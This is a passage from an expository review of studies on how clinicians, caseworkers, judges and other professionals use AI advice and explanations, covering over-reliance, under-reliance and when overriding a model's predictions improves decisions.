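| Chain of thought | 91–94% | 30% |

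Where there are two figures, one is for outputs whose explanation was correct and the other for outputs whose explanation contained errors.

Radiologists who read the chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Any advantage came from accepting correct diagnoses more often. This reduces underreliance, which is a benefit, but Spitzer and colleagues describe a different effect.

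The results for right diagnoses also suggest that radiologists may not have read GPT-4's reasoning closely. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time if its reasoning was correct and 94.0% of the time if its reasoning contained errors. If they had been checking each step, the errors should have led some of them to disagree. They may instead have recognised the diagnosis as soon as GPT-4 suggested it, or found a detailed argument persuasive without examining it.

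The list of five diagnoses was much worse at protecting people from mistakes, although doctors are trained to consider alternatives in just this way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so a radiologist chooses from it and stops thinking of other possibilities. They cite experiments in which Fischhoff used fault trees, diagrams of what could make a machine fail, to study how well people notice what a diagram leaves out. Their suggestion is plausible, but GPT-4 made its mistakes on different patients in different formats, so the wrong diagnoses in one group may have been harder to spot.

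No group of radiologists did as well as GPT-4 alone, so even the best combination of radiologist and explanation did not achieve complementary performance.

### What the explanation adds to the advice

In three other experiments, each doctor worked first with the AI's advice and later with an explanation added, so differences in skill between groups can't explain the results.

| Experiment | No AI | AI's advice | Advice and explanation |
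|---|---|---|---|
| 76 dermatologists, correct diagnoses | not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, correct diagnoses | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 8 diabetes clinicians, average error in insulin dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |

The dermatologists took part in an eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Each judged 16 magnified photographs of skin, half showing melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and half showing harmless moles. The explanations named the features that had led to the AI's diagnosis and outlined them on the photograph. The researchers had trained the AI on features that dermatologists had marked, so the explanations used terms that doctors use.

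The gain of 2.8 points was statistically significant (P = 0.013), but it was less than half a photograph per person. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. Among the 25 who came to a supervised session, where the researchers used a more precise eye tracker, the gain was 2.3 points and was not significant.

Everyone in the study saw the AI's diagnoses alone first. At least two weeks later they saw the same photographs, in the same sequence, with explanations added. They may have done better simply because they had practised, or because they took more care the second time. Let *e* be the benefit of the explanation and *p* the benefit of going second. Everyone went from advice alone to advice with explanations, so the experiment measured

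$$\text{second session} - \text{first session} = e + p$$

If half of the dermatologists had seen the explanations first, the difference between explanations and advice alone would have been *e* − *p* for them. Averaging the two halves would have cancelled *p* and left *e*, as long as nobody carried over what they learned from the explanations to the cases with advice alone.

Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors are bad at recognising medical images they have seen before. This addresses whether the doctors remembered particular photographs, but not whether they got better at the task with practice. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that changes in how carefully people worked could have affected the result.

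In the 753 judgements with reported eye movements, the dermatologists agreed with the AI 86% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. The AI had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) of 86.5% in testing, which was higher than the dermatologists achieved with its help, so part of their improvement could have come from following it slightly more often. The average number of points at which their eyes stopped also rose with explanations, from 14.2 to 16.7 when they agreed with the AI and from 19.6 to 22.7 when they disagreed.

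*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment with neurosurgeons that used 25 brain scans, with heatmaps as the explanations. Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised the neurosurgeons' accuracy by 5.2 points. Adding the heatmap raised it by only another 0.8 points, which was not significant. The neurosurgeons saw the conditions in a fixed sequence, so practice may account for some of the gain from the heatmap.

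### Explanations that agree with the doctor

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians set for 40 hospital patients with those chosen by a panel of three specialists. With both the AI's dose and its explanation, the clinicians came significantly closer to the panel than they did with no AI. Neither adding the dose nor then adding the explanation made a significant difference by itself. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the dose and 8.5 with the explanation as well, though some of this confidence may have been unjustified.

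The explanations were a variant of SHAP that gives credit to pairs of inputs as well as to single inputs. This variant would have suited the sepsis example, where much of the danger came from high lactate and fast breathing together. Some of the explanations contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after his insulin was cut, which is a reason to give more insulin, but the explanation counted this combination as a reason to give less.

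They corrected this by adding medical rules to the way the explanation was calculated. The proportion of items that specialists judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. But the rules changed only the explanation, not the model that recommended the dose. If the original explanation misdescribed the model, the rules may have made it more accurate. But if the model had in fact lowered the dose because the patient's blood sugar was rising, the original explanation revealed a fault that the corrected one hid. Specialists can judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, but this doesn't tell them whether it matches how the model calculated the dose.

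The clinicians paid attention to the explanations. For ten patients, He and colleagues kept the AI's recommended dose but secretly replaced the explanation with nonsense by shuffling the inputs and the amounts credited to them. The AI then became less helpful and sometimes harmful, most of all for the junior clinicians, so an explanation can do harm even when the advice is sound.

The size of the harm is uncertain because He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who sees a nonsensical explanation ought to become less confident, but this would lower the score even if she still chose the right dose.

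### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

In the insulin experiment, the senior clinicians gained little from good explanations and lost less from bad ones than the junior clinicians did. The senior clinicians had only a few more years of experience, and each group had four people. The dermatology study found no relation between experience and how much explanations helped.

A better-known experiment on mammograms directly tested whether experience protects radiologists against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a rating that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from a new AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to give the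 radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was right, experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the least experienced to give the correct rating. But they still got most of these mammograms wrong, and at this rate a hospital could not rely on its senior staff to catch even half of the system's errors.

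Radiologists are probably misled less often in practice. Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and nobody's health depended on the answers. But people have even more reason to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in an ordinary clinic.

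Wrong advice may mislead doctors about as much when they think it comes from a human expert as when they think it comes from an AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice under one label or the other, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount.

An AI can also mislead professionals when it fails to mark a problem. Ten readers in the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without prompts from an AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect is real, explanations are poorly suited to solving it, because a heatmap can show why the AI marked a spot, but there is no mark to explain when the AI misses a cancer.

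Training in how AI works doesn't fully protect professionals from bad advice either. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received suggestions from a language model. Some received correct suggestions, while others received suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

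Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Participants judged whether X-rays of arms and hands showed an injury or other abnormality. They saw the AI's heatmap before its diagnosis, the reverse of the usual order. The AI had done well on its test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Its feedback improved accuracy in general, but not when the AI was wrong, nor for students looking at X-rays with an abnormality. Participants trusted the AI less by the end, which was reasonable given how often it failed. Since everyone saw both the heatmap and the diagnosis, the experiment can't show whether they would have done as well with the diagnosis alone.

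### When doctors reject good advice

A hospital that worries only about wrong advice may overlook the risk that doctors fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Half had the usual reference material, and half could also use GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which doctors had used GPT-4 scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

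Doctors who used GPT-4 could ask it to explain its answers, so a lack of explanations can't be the whole reason they gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but didn't test either possibility.

Ud Din and colleagues summarise a study that found a similar result with real patients in an emergency department. Its 45 doctors received an AI's predictions with heatmaps while they worked. The model was accurate, but the doctors didn't change their diagnoses. This is underreliance only if some of those diagnoses were wrong and the AI could have corrected them.

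*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured how often the same clinicians accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice. The researchers recruited 59 nurses and nine doctors through a paid survey panel and showed each 21 invented patients with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.5% of the right ones. The 16.5% may be too high, because the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections.

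Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of them. A hospital that surveyed its nurses about their trust might conclude that they could tell good advice from bad, even though many were following both.

Whether this pattern of acceptance is good enough depends on the AI. The participants made the right choice 66% of the time, which was much better than the 48% they would have scored by accepting everything. Suppose they worked instead with an AI that was right 90% of the time, and still accepted 83.5% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice:

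$$0.9 \times 83.5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 80\%$$

They would now do worse than if they had accepted everything. In practice, people might accept more advice as they saw that the AI was reliable, but they would probably also accept more of its mistakes. The study didn't compare different explanations, so we can't tell from it whether an explanation would have improved the balance between accepting good advice and rejecting mistakes.

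### What clinicians prefer

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked ten hospital doctors in Pavia, Italy, about three kinds of explanation. The doctors saw the records of emergency room patients with COVID-19 and a model's prediction of whether each one needed to stay in hospital. For each patient they also saw a SHAP attribution, a set of if-then rules, and a diagram of probabilities from an inherently interpretable model. They preferred SHAP because it was simple.

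Each doctor judged five patients for whom the model was right, then five for whom it was wrong. They had all three explanations in front of them, including the one they liked best. On average they agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones (72%), even if they accepted all 50 right ones.

The doctors may not be entirely to blame, because the study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. A doctor who agreed with a prediction that a patient could go home may have been right, even if the hospital had admitted that patient. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made agreement more likely.

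In the experiment with GPT-4, radiologists rated the three kinds of output as about equally helpful, but those who saw the ranked list followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often as the others. A hospital that had asked them which output was most useful would therefore have had no reason to avoid the list.

More detail doesn't necessarily help either. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed AI explanations. As the detail increased, the clinicians found the explanations harder to understand and their diagnoses got worse, while their trust in the AI stayed about the same.

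### What researchers measured

Of the 51 medical imaging studies reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues, 34 directly measured how explanations affected decisions. Thirty-three measured whether clinicians understood the explanations, and 33 measured whether they trusted the AI. Only 22 directly measured whether clinicians found the explanations useful for deciding what to do, and 20 of those reported good results.

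Of the 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. These results look much more favorable to explanations than those of the experiments described so far, but some of the studies compared explained advice with no AI at all. Ud Din and colleagues include the experiment with neurosurgeons among the 23, although nearly all of its improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% came from the AI's diagnosis and the heatmap added no significant benefit.

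Most of the studies are also small, with 33 of the 51 involving ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated 31 of the 51 at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. Three of those eight are the study of neurosurgeons, the one in the emergency department and the one with increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer diagnoses. None of the three found that explanations clearly improved decisions.

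Only six of the 51 studies directly measured whether explanations made clinicians more or less likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In both studies where they helped, the researchers had designed them to counter overreliance. One study made the AI's advice harder to accept without thinking, and the other gave doctors contrasting explanations to weigh against each other.

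## What do experts know that the model does not, and do they use it well?

The doctors in most of these experiments judged a scan, a photograph or a short written case, so they knew little about the patient that the AI didn't. At work they would also have examined the patient and talked to the family. This contextual expertise, meaning a professional's knowledge of the case, the setting and how the data arose, is a strong reason to leave the final decision to a person. It helps only if the professional can tell when it should outweigh the model's advice. Child protection workers have managed this in several studies, while bail judges and hiring managers have mostly done worse by overruling an algorithm.

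### The professor with a broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. It uses facts such as his age and academic field, and gives a probability of 90%. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would then abandon the 90% estimate. But nobody would have thought to include broken legs in the formula, because they are too rare for past data to show what difference they make.

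Some psychologists thought every case was a little like this. Gordon Allport called it a fallacy to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Meehl defended the inference. Someone who knows nothing else about the boy has no better figure, and someone who knows more can improve on it only by judging correctly how much the extra facts matter. Meehl accepted that a fact like a broken leg should overturn the formula, but he warned that people find such exceptions far too often. The studies he reviewed that compared formulas with clinicians strongly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a later assessment of his work, finds that this conclusion "has stood up extremely well".

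*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania. An interviewer met each prisoner, read the file and made a recommendation, which the parole board followed in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for example by committing a crime or absconding. The interviewers' ratings were almost useless for predicting who would fail, with a correlation of 0.06 at best. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22. That is still a poor prediction, but it was better than that of the interviewers, who had the same facts and had also met the prisoners.

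Robyn Dawes tested the same idea at the University of Oregon, where he wanted to automatically reject applicants for graduate study in psychology if their grades and test scores were too low. He told his colleagues that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he also included some from below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was someone above it with a comparable one. The test shows how a strength can seem exceptional when one looks at a single file, though it doesn't prove that the rejected applicants would have been poor students.

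Knowing more can even make people worse at using a formula. In another experiment, researchers asked participants to pick the winners of a baseball award and told them that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. Both groups averaged fewer than 14, but people who knew a lot about baseball scored lower than people who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less often.

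### When does overruling the model help?

Suppose a model makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 10 of them wrong. An expert overrules it 15 times. Six of those predictions were wrong, so she corrects them, but the other nine were right, so she turns them into mistakes. The total number of errors is now

$$10 - 6 + 9 = 13$$

Six of her fifteen overrides fell on the model's errors, whereas fifteen chosen at random would have hit only one or two. She can tell doubtful predictions from sound ones, but the decisions still got worse.

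If she overrules *n* predictions and *k* of them were wrong, she removes *k* errors and adds *n* − *k*. Overruling therefore helps only when *k* is more than half of *n*, and in this example it is 40%. Whether she reaches a half depends on the model as well as on her. Let *q* be the share of predictions that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong predictions she overrules, and *f* the share of right predictions she overrules. She reduces the number of errors when

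$$qs > (1-q)f \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{s}{f} > \frac{1-q}{q}$$

Here she overrules 60% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones, so *s*/*f* is 6. With a model that is wrong 10% of the time, it would have to be more than 9. This is what happens to the same expert with better and worse models:

| Model's errors in 100 cases | Errors she corrects | Right predictions she spoils | Errors afterwards |
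|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 10.6 |

The doctor's judgement improves the decisions of a mediocre model but makes those of an excellent one much worse. When a model is rarely wrong, most of the errors she thinks she has spotted are false alarms, as with the sepsis alert. A hospital that buys a more accurate model therefore needs its doctors to overrule it less often.

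The threshold of one half applies when there are two possible answers and both mistakes are equally serious. With several possible diagnoses, rejecting a wrong one helps only if the doctor then finds the right one. If she finds it half the time, at least two-thirds of her overrides must be of wrong diagnoses for her to break even. When one mistake is more serious than the other, the threshold can be lower or higher than one half. In the sepsis example, where the action threshold was 20%, overruling the model to treat does more good than harm if more than 20% of those patients have sepsis. If the doctor overrules it to withhold antibiotics, more than 80% of those patients must be free of sepsis.

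### What the formula leaves out

Experts may know facts that never get into the record, such as the patient's seizure or a child crying in the background, which a call screener might hear. At Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues estimated that student advisers could have relied on information outside the algorithm for about two-thirds of their interventions. The professional's advantage may disappear once someone records such a fact and adds it to the model. Dawes and colleagues mention a study in which an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients predicted better than the APACHE-II formula, but its successor, APACHE-III, did better than doctors' judgement. Facts like the broken leg are harder to add because there are so many kinds and each is rare.

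A professional may also know how the data arose, which changes what the recorded facts mean. A child with no previous reports may have a safe home, or may have moved last month from a county whose records the model can't access, and a caseworker may know which. A nurse might know that a very high potassium reading came from a damaged blood sample. Such knowledge can show them that the model's estimate is wrong for a particular case, even if its arithmetic is correct.

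A professional may know what can be done about a risk, which even a perfect estimate of that risk doesn't include. A social worker may know that an aunt has offered to take the child for a week, and a doctor may know that the intensive care unit is full. These facts affect which action is best but don't change how accurate the prediction is.

Finally, a professional may disagree with the model about the goal. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia courts, where judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth makes a person more likely to reoffend, but many people also think it makes them less to blame. It would be wrong to count each lenient sentence as a failed prediction, because the judges weren't trying to sentence by risk alone. Data on reoffending can show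 how much harm this leniency does, but not whether it is right.

### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a rare chance to see whether professionals notice a model's mistakes on the job. The county's screening tool sometimes read facts about a family's history as zero, so call screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020).

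The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Of the cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations' results support these choices. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

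Scores that were too high were harder to spot, and the screeners showed a clear reaction to them only at the top of the scale. If the estimated risk of foster care was 18 or more out of 20, the tool flagged the case and the screener needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

They paid some attention to the tool. They investigated 58% of the cases that deserved this flag before the tool was introduced and 71% afterwards, while the overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

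Much of what the screeners knew was in principle available to the tool. The screeners could listen to the caller and open the same county records, which still had the correct entries. They had also learned to read those records before the score was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who started the job later would do as well.

The tool showed no explanation, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think one could have helped or hurt. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros. But the screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the records, in which case they would have missed more of the errors.

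The data may exaggerate the screeners' success. The recalculated scores used records that could have changed as a case developed, for instance if someone new turned out to be the suspected abuser. If investigations uncovered such facts, the original scores would tend to look too low for the families that screeners chose to investigate, even if the screeners had noticed nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably affected the scores less than the fault did.

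### Did the screeners reduce racial disparities?

Cheng and colleagues (2022) used records from the same county to compare the screeners' decisions with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They reported that the screeners had cut the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give these new figures for cases where the screeners had a choice:

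| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held after the correction. Part of the difference arises because the simulation assumes that every child the tool rates as high risk is investigated. That is far more children than the screeners could visit, and a higher overall rate tends to widen the gap in percentage points. But the ratio differs too. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for the screeners.

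The first row of the table shows that the screeners' own gap was almost the same before they had the tool, which makes the result less impressive. They mostly avoided adopting the tool's disparity and did little to reduce their own. Whether a smaller gap means better decisions also depends on which children were in danger.

In the first analysis, the tool alone was right more often than the screeners, by 51.0% to 46.5%. With the corrected data, the screeners were ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. They also question the test itself. It scores the screeners on how well they predict the tool's own targets, such as whether a child later goes into foster care, and an investigation can change that outcome.

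Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed the screeners and watched them work. They found that many screeners wanted to know whether a child was safe now, whereas the tool predicted foster care over the next two years. The screeners relied on details from the call that the tool didn't have. The county had told them little about how the tool worked, so some made a game of guessing a family's score before looking at it. They also felt pressure from the organisation not to overrule the tool too often, so a screener who followed a score didn't necessarily agree with it.

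### A randomised trial with social workers

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested a similar tool in a Colorado county. Social workers there meet each weekday morning in teams of about five to review new reports and decide which families to investigate. They investigate in about 30% of cases. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the teams could look up a risk score only for randomly chosen families. They were free to ignore the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

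Children in families with an available score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterwards, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Hospital admissions are a better test than foster care placements because the child protection agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital. But they miss abuse and neglect that don't lead to hospital treatment.

This result is puzzling at first because the software computed the score from child welfare records that the teams could already open, so an ideal reasoner would have gained nothing from it. The teams also didn't simply send more investigators to the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' discussion notes. With the score available, the teams seem to have paid more attention to the family's make-up and recent changes in its circumstances. The score may have saved them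 the work of piecing together the family's history, leaving more time for the new allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, which fits this explanation.

Grimon and Mills suggest that the teams may also have considered how much a visit would reduce the risk to a child, which the tool could not estimate. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, which a visit would lower only to 38% because the family has refused help many times. Another has a 20% chance, which a visit would lower to 10%. The first child would have the higher risk score, but visiting the second would prevent five times as much harm.

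They estimate that the teams with the tool did better than either the teams or the tool would have done alone, which would be complementary performance in a real workplace. But the trial could only compare the teams' decisions with and without the tool, because letting the tool decide by itself was neither legal nor practical, so the claim that the teams beat the tool depends on simulations. The results on race are also tentative. Gaps in harm between groups of children fell by about half, but these estimates were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

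The trial measured the value of having a score. It didn't test whether an explanation of the score would have added anything.

### Judges and hiring managers

Bail judges have a poorer record. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation about releasing a defendant before trial. It is hard to tell whether such a judge was right, because nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if free. The court's way of assigning cases gave judges similar defendants, so the researchers could compare lenient judges with strict ones. The behaviour of people whom a lenient judge released but a strict judge would have jailed shows roughly what the strict judge's jailed defendants would have done.

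About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, seemingly because they used relevant facts that it lacked, while the rest seemed to overreact to striking details of a case. This evidence about the judges' reasoning is indirect, but the pattern fits Meehl's fear that a few people would spot real exceptions to a formula and many more would imagine them.

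Discretion can also worsen racial disparities. Kentucky judges who received a recommendation based on a risk score overruled it to set harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, according to research by Albright that Lee and colleagues summarise. A randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment found that providing its score made little difference to bail decisions, but Grimon and Mills point out that the trial involved only one judge.

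Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that hiring managers, too, did worse when they relied on their own judgement. They studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs and rated each applicant green, yellow or red. People hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. But some managers often passed over a green applicant for a yellow one, and their recruits left sooner than those of managers who made fewer exceptions. If the managers had been acting on something useful learned in interviews, their exceptions should have led to better recruits. The researchers also found no sign that the exceptions led to more productive staff, which managers might have cared about more than how long people stayed.

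Grimon and Mills suggest that it helped the social workers to have information the tool lacked and to discuss each case as a group. A judge or a hiring manager usually decides alone. Their guess is reasonable, but no study has compared the same professionals deciding alone and in groups with everything else held constant. The tools also differed in accuracy, which affects how often overriding them corrects a mistake.

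### How to tell whether an expert adds information

An expert can have knowledge that the model lacks and still make worse decisions than the model. Alur and colleagues (2023) devised a test only for whether the expert has such knowledge. It compares cases that the model can't distinguish but the expert treated differently.

Suppose a hospital finds 20 pairs of patients with matching readings. In each pair, a doctor judged that one patient had sepsis and the other didn't, and exactly one of them did. If she knew nothing beyond the readings, she would be guessing, and would be right in about 10 pairs. If she was right in 16 or more, she very probably knew something else, because guessing would do that well only about 0.6% of the time.

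In practice the pairs are rarely perfect matches, and the doctor may give a number instead of a yes or no. The test therefore swaps her judgements within pairs at random, many times, and checks whether her real judgements fit the outcomes better than the swapped ones. If her real judgements almost always fit at least as well, she has information that the readings don't contain. The test doesn't identify that information, and it can mislead if the paired patients differ in a reading that she noticed.

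Alur and colleagues applied this to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors' decisions contained information that a standard risk score left out, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have replaced the doctors with the score and lost that information.

Such knowledge may be more useful when professionals make the observations and a formula combines them. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then incurable. Pathologists rated nine features of tissue samples and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings predicted survival moderately well.

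### One weight for every case

Someone who has information the model lacks should follow the model closely in ordinary cases and depart from it when that information matters. But Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend to give the model's advice the same weight every time.

A shop manager might forecast sales with the help of an algorithm. In ordinary weeks the algorithm is exactly right and her own guess is off by 20 units. In the week of a local festival, which is not in the algorithm's data, her guess is exactly right and the algorithm is off by 60. If she always averages the two forecasts, she will be off by 10 in ordinary weeks and by 30 in the festival week. She gives her own judgement too much weight in ordinary weeks, when she has nothing to add, and too little in the festival week, when she does.

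Telling her to trust the algorithm more would reduce the small errors but increase the large one, and telling her to trust it less would do the opposite. She needs a way to tell the two kinds of week apart. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people's errors fell by about a quarter when they could see which features the algorithm used, even though they couldn't see its calculation. A manager who sees that the algorithm uses price and season but not local events knows to intervene when there is a local event. People did even better when the researchers had them adjust the algorithm's forecast only for what it had left out, instead of averaging it with their own.

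This is one of the few kinds of explanation we have a clear reason to think would help an expert, and it is much simpler than a feature attribution.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Some professionals hardly react to a model's output. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with admissions officers at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models on the university's past decisions to score applications from 1 to 10. One model used a single year of applications and the other used two. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Beside each application, the officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

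Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants when the officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.21). The difference also didn't grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened, which suggests that the officers weren't following the scores.

However, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 1 percentage point. Where only 4 in 100 applicants get in, an effect that large would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that a lucky score decides who gets in, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough for an applicant to care about.

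The officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it as a rough guide without thinking that a 6 differed much from a 7. Lee and colleagues can't tell which. The university presented the score as a hint about which files deserved a closer look, and never used it as a cut-off. The officers also had the essays and the recommendation letters, and the models had not used the letters. By contrast, the radiologists who followed made-up ratings of mammograms had been given them as the AI's answer to the same question they were deciding.

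The result also does not show that the officers judged well. Resisting an arbitrary score is good, but people who ignored all advice would have produced the same result, and there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

### Can doctors learn from what happens next?

Professionals might learn when to doubt a model by seeing how its cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with doctors recruited online. Each doctor treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

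The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way. At the end the doctors rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective):

| Drug | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
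|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors followed the labels and kept believing them. When the drug worked, the average doctor withheld it from about 13 of the 30 patients labeled "less sensitive", and six or seven more of those 13 would have recovered if they had received it. When the drug had no effect, the doctors still rated it as fairly effective.

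Because of their own choices, the doctors saw only part of the evidence. To learn whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare patients who got it with patients who didn't. In the second experiment, the average doctor left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The doctors saw many patients get better after taking the drug and few get better without it. A wrong label can go unnoticed because doctors who follow it see fewer of the untreated patients who would show that it is wrong.

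Too few comparisons can't be the whole explanation. The same doctors treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered. Despite seeing these results, the doctors rated the drug 47 out of 100.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, the drug or how the AI worked, and medicine trains them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They might not have thought sixty patients were enough to overturn a system they assumed had already been validated. This could justify following the labels, at least for a while. These reasons seem to do less to justify the ratings in the second experiment, because the AI had said only which patients would respond better, and the doctors knew that the drug was still unproven.

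On a real ward, a doctor would know much more about the disease but learn less from outcomes. She might not hear what happened to a patient for weeks, if at all, and patients would differ in many ways besides their treatment. Vinas and colleagues gave their doctors an answer within seconds, 60 times in a row, and most still didn't discover that the labels meant nothing.

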